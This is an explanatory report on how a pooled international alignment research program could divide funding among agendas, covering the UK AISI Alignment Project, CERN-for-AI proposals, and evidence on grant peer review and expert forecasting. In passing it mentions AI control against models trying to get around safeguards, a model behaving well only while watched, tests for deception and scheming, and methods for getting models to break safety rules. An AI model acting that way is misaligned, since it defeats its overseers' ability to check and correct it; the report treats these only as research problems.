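# How a pooled international alignment research program should choose among competing agendas

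## What would a pooled alignment program have to choose between?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend and remain correctable, including systems more capable than the people who use them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, funds such work. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the task as building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Companies already have methods for this, and the models they sell mostly behave as intended, but the same methods may stop working as systems become more capable and autonomous.

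Alignment researchers disagree about which approach to take, and over time they have gathered around different agendas. An agenda is a sustained line of research with its own theory of how it would make AI safe. A project is a much smaller piece of work by one team, with a budget and an end date. A pooled program is a research effort that several governments, companies or foundations pay for together under shared rules. It cannot fund every agenda, so it needs a rule for dividing its researchers and its compute (the chips and cloud time used to run AI experiments). It has to choose without certainty about which agendas will succeed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", even though OpenAI has a large alignment staff.

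### Six agendas and what they assume

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model computes internally by splitting the model into components and checking what each one causes. They assume that a model's inner workings break down into parts people can recognize, and that a dangerous aim would be visible there even if the model's behavior looked safe.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, usually with help from other AI systems. In one version, called debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. The theory behind debate predicts that the models will behave safely once they have settled into their best strategies, so the agenda depends on ordinary training getting them there. Resolution, a nonprofit that works on this problem among others, calls debate useless if training can't find those strategies.

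In learning theory, mathematicians study how training turns data into behavior, hoping to predict what a model will do in situations its developers never tested. This work will be useful only if future AI is still built on something like today's neural networks, and if those networks are regular enough for a theory to describe.

Some researchers would rather build AI without goals than try to give it the right ones. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system named Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses, and a second, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Such a system can make the world safer only if it is useful enough that people choose it over AI agents that act on their own.

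Formal verification means stating a safety property mathematically and proving that a system cannot violate it. Its supporters assume that someone can define "safe" in a complex setting, and that developers will accept designs simple enough to verify.

In evaluation, the most familiar of the six, testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before anyone relies on it. They have to assume that the danger will appear during testing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which works on guarantees specified in advance, considers testing crucial for finding failures but unable to show that whole classes of problems are absent.

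Most people in the field work on something else. Arb Research, a group that publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, in which the company that trained a model repeatedly adjusts its outputs. According to Arb Research, this is enough only if progress is fairly smooth, models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and their concepts roughly resemble human ones.

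The same review labels each agenda by the kind of future it is meant for. Iterative alignment targets an average case. Taking a model apart to recover its internal algorithm targets the worst case, and so does AI control, the design of safeguards that would hold even against a model trying to get around them. A reviewer who expects the average case has little reason to fund worst-case work, while one who expects the worst case will think most of those 500 people are working on the wrong agendas. The two could agree on the quality of every proposal and still disagree about what to fund, because they have different forecasts about AI, and reading the proposals more carefully will not settle which forecast is right.

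Another difficulty is that agendas can share assumptions. Evaluation and iterative alignment, for example, could both fail if a model learns to behave well only while people are watching. Funding several agendas protects less than it seems to when they can fail for the same reason, a problem called correlated failure. Agendas can also need each other. Resolution's founders argue that learning theory may show when and how to intervene in training but not what behavior to aim for, which scalable oversight could supply. If they are right, the value of funding one depends on whether anyone is funding the other, and scoring each agenda separately will not capture that.

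### Three decisions, four tools

Discussions of research funding tend to conflate three decisions. The first is how to divide the budget between agendas, such as interpretability and formal verification. The second is which projects to fund within each agenda. The third is how to split the money between people and compute, and agendas differ a good deal in how much compute they need. A theorist needs a salary and perhaps some access to AI models, whereas interpretability research on the largest models seems to need large amounts of compute.

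Evidence about one of these decisions does not necessarily apply to the others. Reviewers may be able to tell a strong interpretability proposal from a weak one without knowing whether interpretability should get more resources than learning theory. That choice depends on the marginal return, which is the gain from giving an agenda the next unit of money, staff or compute. An excellent agenda that already employs hundreds of people may have a lower marginal return than a mediocre one that employs ten.

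Funders have four main tools. In expert ranking, reviewers score the candidates and the program funds them in order of score until the money runs out. In a partial lottery, experts screen the proposals and a random draw decides among those they cannot rank. A portfolio is a set of agendas that a funder chooses for how they perform together. A program manager is an expert whom the funder hires for a fixed term, with authority to design a program and to pick, change and stop its projects.

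Funders combine these methods in practice. At ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, outside and in-house experts evaluate proposals independently, then a program director considers the whole portfolio and recommends the final selection. Ranking and lotteries need many comparable candidates, so they suit choosing projects but not dividing money among six or eight agendas.

### The Alignment Project

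The closest existing thing to a pooled alignment program is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched on July 30, 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its public backers include Canada's AI Safety Institute, its Australian counterpart, ARIA and the UK's main research funding body. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the first companies to join, alongside philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI says its money funds more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted and had no influence on the selection.

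The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants then worked with the institute's staff to refine their theory of change, plan and budget. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed four weeks for this. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding. The winners came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million goes to them, the average grant will be about £450,000.

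Most of the choosing therefore took place early. An applicant had about one chance in eight of being shortlisted and, once shortlisted, about three in five of being funded. Of roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, some 700 were rejected at the first stage, before a full proposal existed. The published timetable allowed one week for that stage, from September 10 to September 17, 2025. UK AISI may well have taken longer, since it planned its funding decisions for November and announced the awards only in February. Still, an evaluation of how well this process picks winners should focus on the first stage, although funders usually describe the in-depth review.

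The winning projects are hard to compare. One is LawZero's Scientist AI. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to deployed AI, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model toward safer outcomes. A reviewer can judge whether each team is capable and its plan feasible, but it is much less clear what ranking the three would mean.

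UK AISI had largely settled the choice between agendas before the applications came in. None of its five criteria compares one agenda with another. Each agenda's share was shaped by the list of research areas that the institute published for applicants, which the UK AISI team wrote that it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrates. That is a defensible judgment about marginal returns, but a small group made it, and the list partly reflects where that group had already been working. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says that the more detailed entries are not necessarily more important, since much of the difference comes from what the team and its collaborators had focused on to date. Projects outside the list were also welcome. The final division between agendas probably resulted from the list, who happened to apply, and 60 separate decisions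 about projects.

The institute also handled people and compute separately, at least in part. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) reproduces the launch announcement, which offered grants of up to £1 million and, separately, up to £5 million in access to compute.

The project's future became uncertain during 2026. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but by August UK AISI's web page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, listed applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. The 60 existing awards still stood. The institute expects to run other academic grants, but those it has offered so far are smaller. UK AISI's *Grants* lists a limit of £200,000 per project for its Challenge Fund.

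In June 2026, members of UK AISI's alignment team, including its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit known for its work on learning theory. Some of them had run the fund, but it is unclear whether their departure is related to the missing second round. A month later, the foundation Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, with $108 million as a base and $52 million conditional on hiring and compute needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The Alignment Project's whole coalition raised £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, which is less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's commitment. Resolution has one funder for now, so it is not a pooled program, but it faces the same allocation problem. Its founders describe their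 plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail".

### The larger plans

Every larger program is still a proposal. The best-known proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that governments set up in 1954 to share equipment no single country could afford. Chatham House, a London policy institute, noted around 2024 that no single, coordinated global institution existed for promoting or researching safer AI, and said one would need its own computing infrastructure, secure long-term funding, and privileged access to commercial laboratories' models. That access could be the hardest to get, because an institute that does not build the most capable systems depends on companies to let it examine theirs.

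The most detailed budget comes from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose that the European Union and its partners spend €30–35 billion over three years, roughly a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project. They want three to ten work programs to run in parallel, arguing that private companies mostly copy one another's strategies and so are likely to fail together. Their sketches of possible programs include interpretability, provably safe AI and systems that imitate human reasoning within set bounds. They consider it too soon to say which agendas should be included, give no rule for choosing them, and leave the division of compute between programs to the proposed institute's leadership.

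Its budget does put far more money into compute than into people. Of an estimated €31.5 billion, €24.5 billion goes to chips, the connections between them and the buildings to house them. Staff account for €4.5 billion, enough for 3,000 people at an average cost of €500,000 a year. Only part of the total would fund alignment research. The institute is also meant to train large models, support European industry and reduce dependence on American companies, and the budget does not separate the cost of making AI trustworthy from the cost of making it competitive.

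In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a still more ambitious version, in which a coalition of companies and countries would first build secure data centers, then speed up safety research together, and only after that scale AI well beyond human ability. He admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", mainly because it lacks a detailed plan that companies and governments would have reason to join.

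The newest calls for international work concern the speed of AI development. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories ask the US government to back joint work between countries on technical and political tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the software developer Willison (2026), but the international effort was still only a proposal. The letter does not request an alignment fund. Tools for pacing would give researchers more time, which could considerably change the right allocation because some agendas need many more years than others to become useful, but someone would still have to decide which agendas to fund.

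## How well do review panels predict which research pays off?

Most funders use expert review to choose research, and a pooled alignment program would rely on it at some point. The Alignment Project used it to turn down about 740 applicants. How much to trust such decisions depends on reviewer agreement and predictive validity, which people often confuse. Reviewer agreement is how closely different reviewers score the same proposal. Predictive validity is how well scores given before the research match its results afterwards.

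Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than predictive validity. Researchers send the same proposals to several reviewers who work independently, then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the proposals. This share, called reliability, runs from 0 to 1. Measuring predictive validity takes years, because someone has to fund the work and then wait to count its results, usually publications, citations or patents.

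Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by their number of references. The committees would make the same worthless decisions. When reviewers disagree so much that scores mostly reflect who happened to be reviewing, the scores can't predict much. In test theory, the correlation between a score and any later outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.2, which is realistic for grant review, caps the correlation at about 0.45.

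### What scores predict at the NIH

The best data come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. It has about 200 review committees, called study sections, each covering one topic. An application's percentile score is its rank among the applications that the same section reviewed that year, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The NIH's institutes then fund applications roughly in that order until their money runs out.

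Li and Agha (2015) followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, in a paper that Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with notes. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. A raw correlation between review scores and these outcomes would prove little, because reviewers might favor well-known applicants, who get cited anyway. So Li and Agha compared grants only with others from the same study section and year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier publications and citations, previous NIH grants, degrees, career stage, institution, gender and ethnicity.

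With all these controls, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. It was also associated with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% of their year and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. Without any controls, the drop in citations was 19%, so the applicants' records and fields explain only about a fifth of the relationship. The reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they would not have learned from a CV.

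Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has a 54% chance of having the better score, counting ties as half (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.54). A coin toss would give 50%. Among the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

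Both findings can be true, partly because they answer different questions. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, thirteen times that drop. A difference of 44 citations is unmistakable across more than 100,000 grants, but it is close to useless to a panel deciding between two proposals.

The other part of the explanation is range restriction, the weakening of a measured correlation when only high-scoring, funded proposals are observed. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates this with a screening test for trainee pilots. Across everyone who took it, the test correlated with success in training at 0.64. The same test correlated at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores, because those candidates differed too little from one another.

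One can estimate roughly how much this matters for the NIH. Let *r* be the correlation in the restricted group, and *u* the spread of scores in that group divided by the spread among all applications. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among all applications is

*R* = (*r*/*u*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²/*u*²)

Fang and colleagues' regression implies a correlation, *r*, of about 0.09. Percentile scores have a standard deviation of about 5.6 in the top 20 and about 29 across all applications, so the ratio *u* is about 0.19. The corrected correlation for all applications, *R*, is then about 0.4, which would be respectable for a forecast of research results. The true figure is probably lower, because the correction assumes a linear relationship. Citations in the study's data fall by 9.6 per percentile point, and at that rate grants beyond about the 40th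 percentile would have fewer than zero citations. The decline must level off somewhere, but nobody can observe where because the NIH hardly ever funds such applications.

Range restriction is a good reason not to call the reviewers incompetent, but a funder whose money runs out at the 10th percentile still has to choose within the range where scores are least predictive. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* draws on both NIH studies to suggest that panels can identify the top 2% and the clearly weak applications but have little ability to rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applications, so its cutoff fell within that range.

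Researchers disagree somewhat about how little scores within the band predict. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, a review of this literature, attributes part of the disagreement to statistical methods. Fang and colleagues analyzed raw citation counts, which a few enormous successes dominate, whereas Li and Agha in effect analyzed percentage differences. Clancy prefers the second approach for data this skewed, but concludes that scores are not very informative under either approach.

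Lindner and Nakamura, who worked for the NIH office that manages most of these reviews, go further and reject all such studies as tests of peer review. About 15% of the new grants they examined from 2007 and 2008 had been funded ahead of applications with better scores. Institute staff had picked these because something in them stood out, and had often negotiated changes to the plan and budget before funding them. If such a project succeeds, its original poor score looks wrong even though it may have been right. Li and Agha's data fit this account, since the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores implied.

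A proper test would fund applications at random across the whole range of scores, but Lindner and Nakamura knew of no such test. A 2009 US stimulus law accidentally created the closest thing to one by giving the NIH money for projects it would normally have rejected. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared these projects with normally funded ones, which produced 13% more publications and had a 7% chance of producing one of the most-cited papers, against 4% for the stimulus projects. The projects that reviewers preferred therefore did better, but by a modest margin, even though they included all the applications with outstanding scores.

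### How far reviewers agree

Review panels' predictions are weak partly because reviewers differ so much about the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a close imitation of the NIH process. They found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. UW–Madison's summary of the study, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from one another in how they did this.

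*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, suggests that discussion does not fix this, though funders usually hope it will. Four panels of experienced NIH reviewers met to discuss applications from the same set of 25. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. For example, three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst.

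Video recordings show that this happened as panel members negotiated what the scores meant. In one meeting, three reviewers each announced a 4, and the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. All three changed to a 5. Each panel settled on its own standard in this way, so a funder who convened only one would have seen a confident consensus. The comparison between panels covers just 12 applications, so the exact figures are uncertain, but there was no sign that discussion brought the panels closer together.

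Range restriction affects these studies too. All 25 applications eventually won funding, some after revision, so the set contained no really bad ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed with complete sets of real submissions that agreement can appear to be zero among the best proposals even when reviewers agree across the full range.

Larger studies find low agreement rather than none. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used reviews by 412 scientists of 48 NIH proposals, about 26 reviews for each proposal. With so many readers they could calculate what a smaller group would achieve. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

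*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The estimated reliability was 0.2 for three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, which implies about 0.08 for one. Reaching even 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. They agreed least about a project's significance, for which a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. This is the opposite of what a program choosing research needs, since it can look up a track record itself and needs experts mainly to judge whether the work matters.

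The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat more encouraging. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, but averaging the three to five reviews that applications typically received raised this to 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Training or replacing harsh reviewers would help little, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen as specialists in an application's subject disagreed roughly 15% more than others, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more to argue about or get the harder cases.

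### Machine learning conferences

Machine learning is the field closest to most alignment research, and its conferences have run experiments that grant agencies have not. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the program that year, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. They agreed to accept 22, about half of what each accepted.

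Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. Again, a different committee would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the organizers asked the senior reviewers involved about these papers, 48% of the answers described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

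The experiment also showed that the committees agreed less when selection was stricter. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that committees picked for talks and other special attention, about 3% of submissions, the other committee would have rejected 89% of one committee's choices. That is only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% at the normal acceptance rate. Picking highlights may be unusually subjective, because committees consider more than quality, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience. Still, it resembles what a grant panel does when it can fund only a few of many good proposals.

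These remain the only direct experiments. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another leading conference, and got 20–25% for 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew about 24-fold over that period, but disagreement did not clearly rise. Huang also checked the method against the 2021 experiment and found that it overstated the committees' consistency, so the real disagreement rate may be higher.

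Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers, and a weak correlation among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. Results from later conferences are similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations for thousands of accepted papers, all small.

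| Papers or grants | Correlation of scores with citations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grants, best 20 percentiles (Fang and colleagues) | 0.09 | about 1% |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.05 | under 1% |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.22 | about 5% |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted (*Automatic Evaluation Metrics*) | 0.09–0.10 | about 1% |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted (*Automatic Evaluation Metrics*) | 0.15 | about 2% |

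Other predictors do better than reviewers' quality scores, so the randomness of citations can't fully explain these numbers. In the 2014 data, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated with citations at 0.25, five times as strongly as their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) presents authors' rankings of their own papers as a powerful predictor of impact beyond peer review. In *ReviewGuard* (2026), an AI model's ranking of papers matched their later citations better than human scores did, including for papers published after its training data ended. Reviewers' quality scores therefore miss some of what predicts citations, though reviewers may be looking for something else, such as rigor. All of these tests concern finished papers, and forecasting the results of future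 work is presumably harder.

### The penalty for novelty

A consistent bias against some kinds of research would be worse than random error for a field in which the established methods may fail. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such a bias by running a real grant competition at a research university. They randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword combinations had never appeared in the earlier literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own expertise, which suggests that experts are hard on their own field rather than protective of it.

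The experiment did not track how the projects turned out, so the low scores could have been deserved. Most new combinations of ideas probably do fail. Li and Agha's results also seem to be evidence against a bias, since NIH scores were best at predicting the most highly cited papers. But Li and Agha could study only funded grants, so if reviewers had rejected the most unusual proposals, the data would not include them and the scores would look just as predictive. The bias that Boudreau and colleagues found is therefore still a concern, particularly for agendas such as Scientist AI that depart from how companies now build AI.

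### The case for review

Defenders of peer review say its main job is to screen out bad work, which studies of funded grants cannot measure. Decent evidence supports them. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the best. The weak correlation among rejected NeurIPS papers also supports the defenders' view, although accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which would reduce their correlation anyway. Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna (2020) of about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals, in which papers with better reviews tended to receive more citations, even among those the journals rejected.

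Agreement about weak proposals is less impressive than it looks, though, because when most applications are rejected, two reviewers will often both say no by chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 23% if decisions had been random. A paper that one committee accepted had a 51% chance of rejection by the other, compared with 77%. Both figures are about a third lower than chance, so the committees were no better at spotting bad papers than good ones, at least by this measure. Screening also rejects some papers that become highly cited. Clancy describes a study of submissions to three leading medical journals. The journals had rejected the 14 submissions that later got the most citations, although editors turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014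 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted.

The defenders' other argument, that citations are a poor measure of value, is stronger. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists cite papers that support their own case. Studies with striking positive results get more citations than equally sound studies that found little, and some papers with over a thousand citations have proved impossible to reproduce. If citations are a noisy measure of value, reviewers may predict value better than the correlations suggest. They may also predict it worse, because prestige can raise both an applicant's scores and the citations that follow.

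Citation counts are an even less reliable measure of value in alignment research. A careful demonstration that a popular safety method fails could be among the most valuable results a program funds, but it might attract few citations if people then abandon the method. Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a subject. A paper on iterative alignment has hundreds of potential citers at AI companies, while one on a neglected theoretical question may have a dozen. A program that judged its reviewers by citations would teach them to prefer crowded agendas, where the marginal return is probably lower.

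### From proposals to whole agendas

Almost none of this research addresses how to choose between agendas. Li and Agha compared each grant only with others from the same committee and year, which suited their question but removed differences between fields from the analysis. NIH reviewers also don't decide how to divide money between cancer and infectious disease, because each institute has its own budget. The studies therefore can't show whether experts can rank interpretability against learning theory.

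Some of the lessons probably still apply. A panel could reasonably reject an agenda with a fatal flaw, such as a proof that assumes its conclusion, since reviewers seem to be best at finding flaws. It should be much more cautious about ranking the remaining agendas, because that depends almost entirely on judging their significance, the quality on which reviewers of ordinary proposals agree least.

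Collecting many reviews of each agenda is practical because there are few agendas to compare. Twelve reviews for each of eight agendas is 96 reviews, whereas twelve for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would have been 9,600. However, averaging reviews removes only the errors that reviewers make independently. If most alignment experts share a mistaken forecast about how AI will develop, averaging a hundred of their reviews won't correct it. Discussion before scoring could also hide the independent errors, as it did in Pier and colleagues' panels. An international program could check for these hidden errors with little extra work by giving the same agendas to two panels that never meet and comparing the results.

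A pooled program could not learn from its own record whether its rankings were any good. Li and Agha had more than 100,000 grants in which to detect a weak signal. A program with eight agendas has only eight outcomes, some of which may not be clear for a decade, and it will have given its lowest-ranked agendas too little money to find out what they could have achieved.

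## Can alignment researchers tell in advance which agendas will work?

Instead of relying on proposals, a pooled program could ask alignment researchers which agendas deserve the money. Several groups have run roughly this kind of survey since late 2024. The surveys measure which agendas experts prefer, but preferring an agenda involves predicting that it will work. There is little evidence on whether experts can make such predictions, and most of it is discouraging.

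### What experts would fund

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to rank research areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, a field that includes alignment but also privacy, fairness and cybersecurity, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated each area within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that a solution would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, with a maximum of 25.

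The table shows the area that comes closest to each of the six agendas described earlier.

| Agenda | Closest area in the survey | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
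| AI without goals | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 | 45 |
| Formal verification | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 | 54 |
| Interpretability | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
| Learning theory | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 8.89 | 68 |

These ratings are too few to make much of a case for funding evaluation over theory, and O'Brien and colleagues call the results only directional. The average area got about five ratings. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including everything under fairness, privacy and accountability. The top area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, rests on three ratings of importance (all 5s) and four of tractability. If one more expert had rated its importance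 at 3, it would have fallen to joint fourth.

Experts rated only the areas they knew, so a gap between two areas' scores may reflect a difference in the areas or in who rated them. Fifty-two of the 53 experts gave at least one area a 4 or better on both questions, which could mean that good opportunities are common or that researchers think well of their own specialty. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check which. An agenda's rank also depends on how the survey divided it. Within interpretability, breaking models down into features and circuits ranked 60th, while checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th.

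Experts disagreed most about verifiable and robust architectures, which covers systems like the one LawZero is designing. The twelve ratings of its importance had a variance of 2.63, and those of its tractability 2.97. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 would have a variance of about 2, so many of the experts must have chosen the ends of the scale. Some apparently consider the area vital and others nearly worthless, so a program that looked only at averages would mistake it for a middling agenda. Feature and circuit analysis was the next most disputed area.

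The two-year, $10 million frame also lowers the rank of long-term work. Eliciting latent knowledge is an attempt to get a model to report what it knows, even where training would have rewarded a more pleasing answer. It scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and ranked joint 19th by importance but 39th by promise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this effect and list such areas separately for funders with more money and patience. Their frame may suit a fund the size of the Alignment Project, but a program with billions to spend would need a different one. The definition of severe harm is another limitation, because research that would prevent an accident killing 100 people may do nothing to prevent the loss of control over AI that many alignment researchers fear.

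Two surveys from 2026 are less useful for this purpose because neither compares alignment agendas. In February, 59 people due to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk, most of them leaders in AI safety, answered a survey on how their community should divide its resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer for preventing takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. Only 15% listed technical safety research among the fields most in need of significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy. Critics objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle. They also thought some respondents had imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one.

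For the larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study of risks. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were in the next five years. They disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misaligned AI, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause, since they had read one another's reasons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work. Judging an agenda is presumably harder than judging a risk, because it requires judging both the danger and whether the research would reduce it.

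### Forecasting which idea will win

Researchers can test forecasts properly when the results arrive in days. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to break its safety rules. They removed the results and asked which idea had won on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) used to compare them. The study's 25 human experts worked in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. Five experts who knew the topic judged each of 45 pairs, and alignment was one of the topics.

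The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs. It was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4%). On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, most of which the experts never judged, it was right 77% of the time.

The test had only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The trained model beat them by only seven pairs. But the other figures don't suggest much hidden skill. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises accuracy to 60%, but if five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would average 69%. Individual experts matched their group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to agreement among conference reviewers. Five coin-tossers would match their own majority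 about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. Mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled the experts, which may be a concern for anyone assessing the more theoretical agendas.

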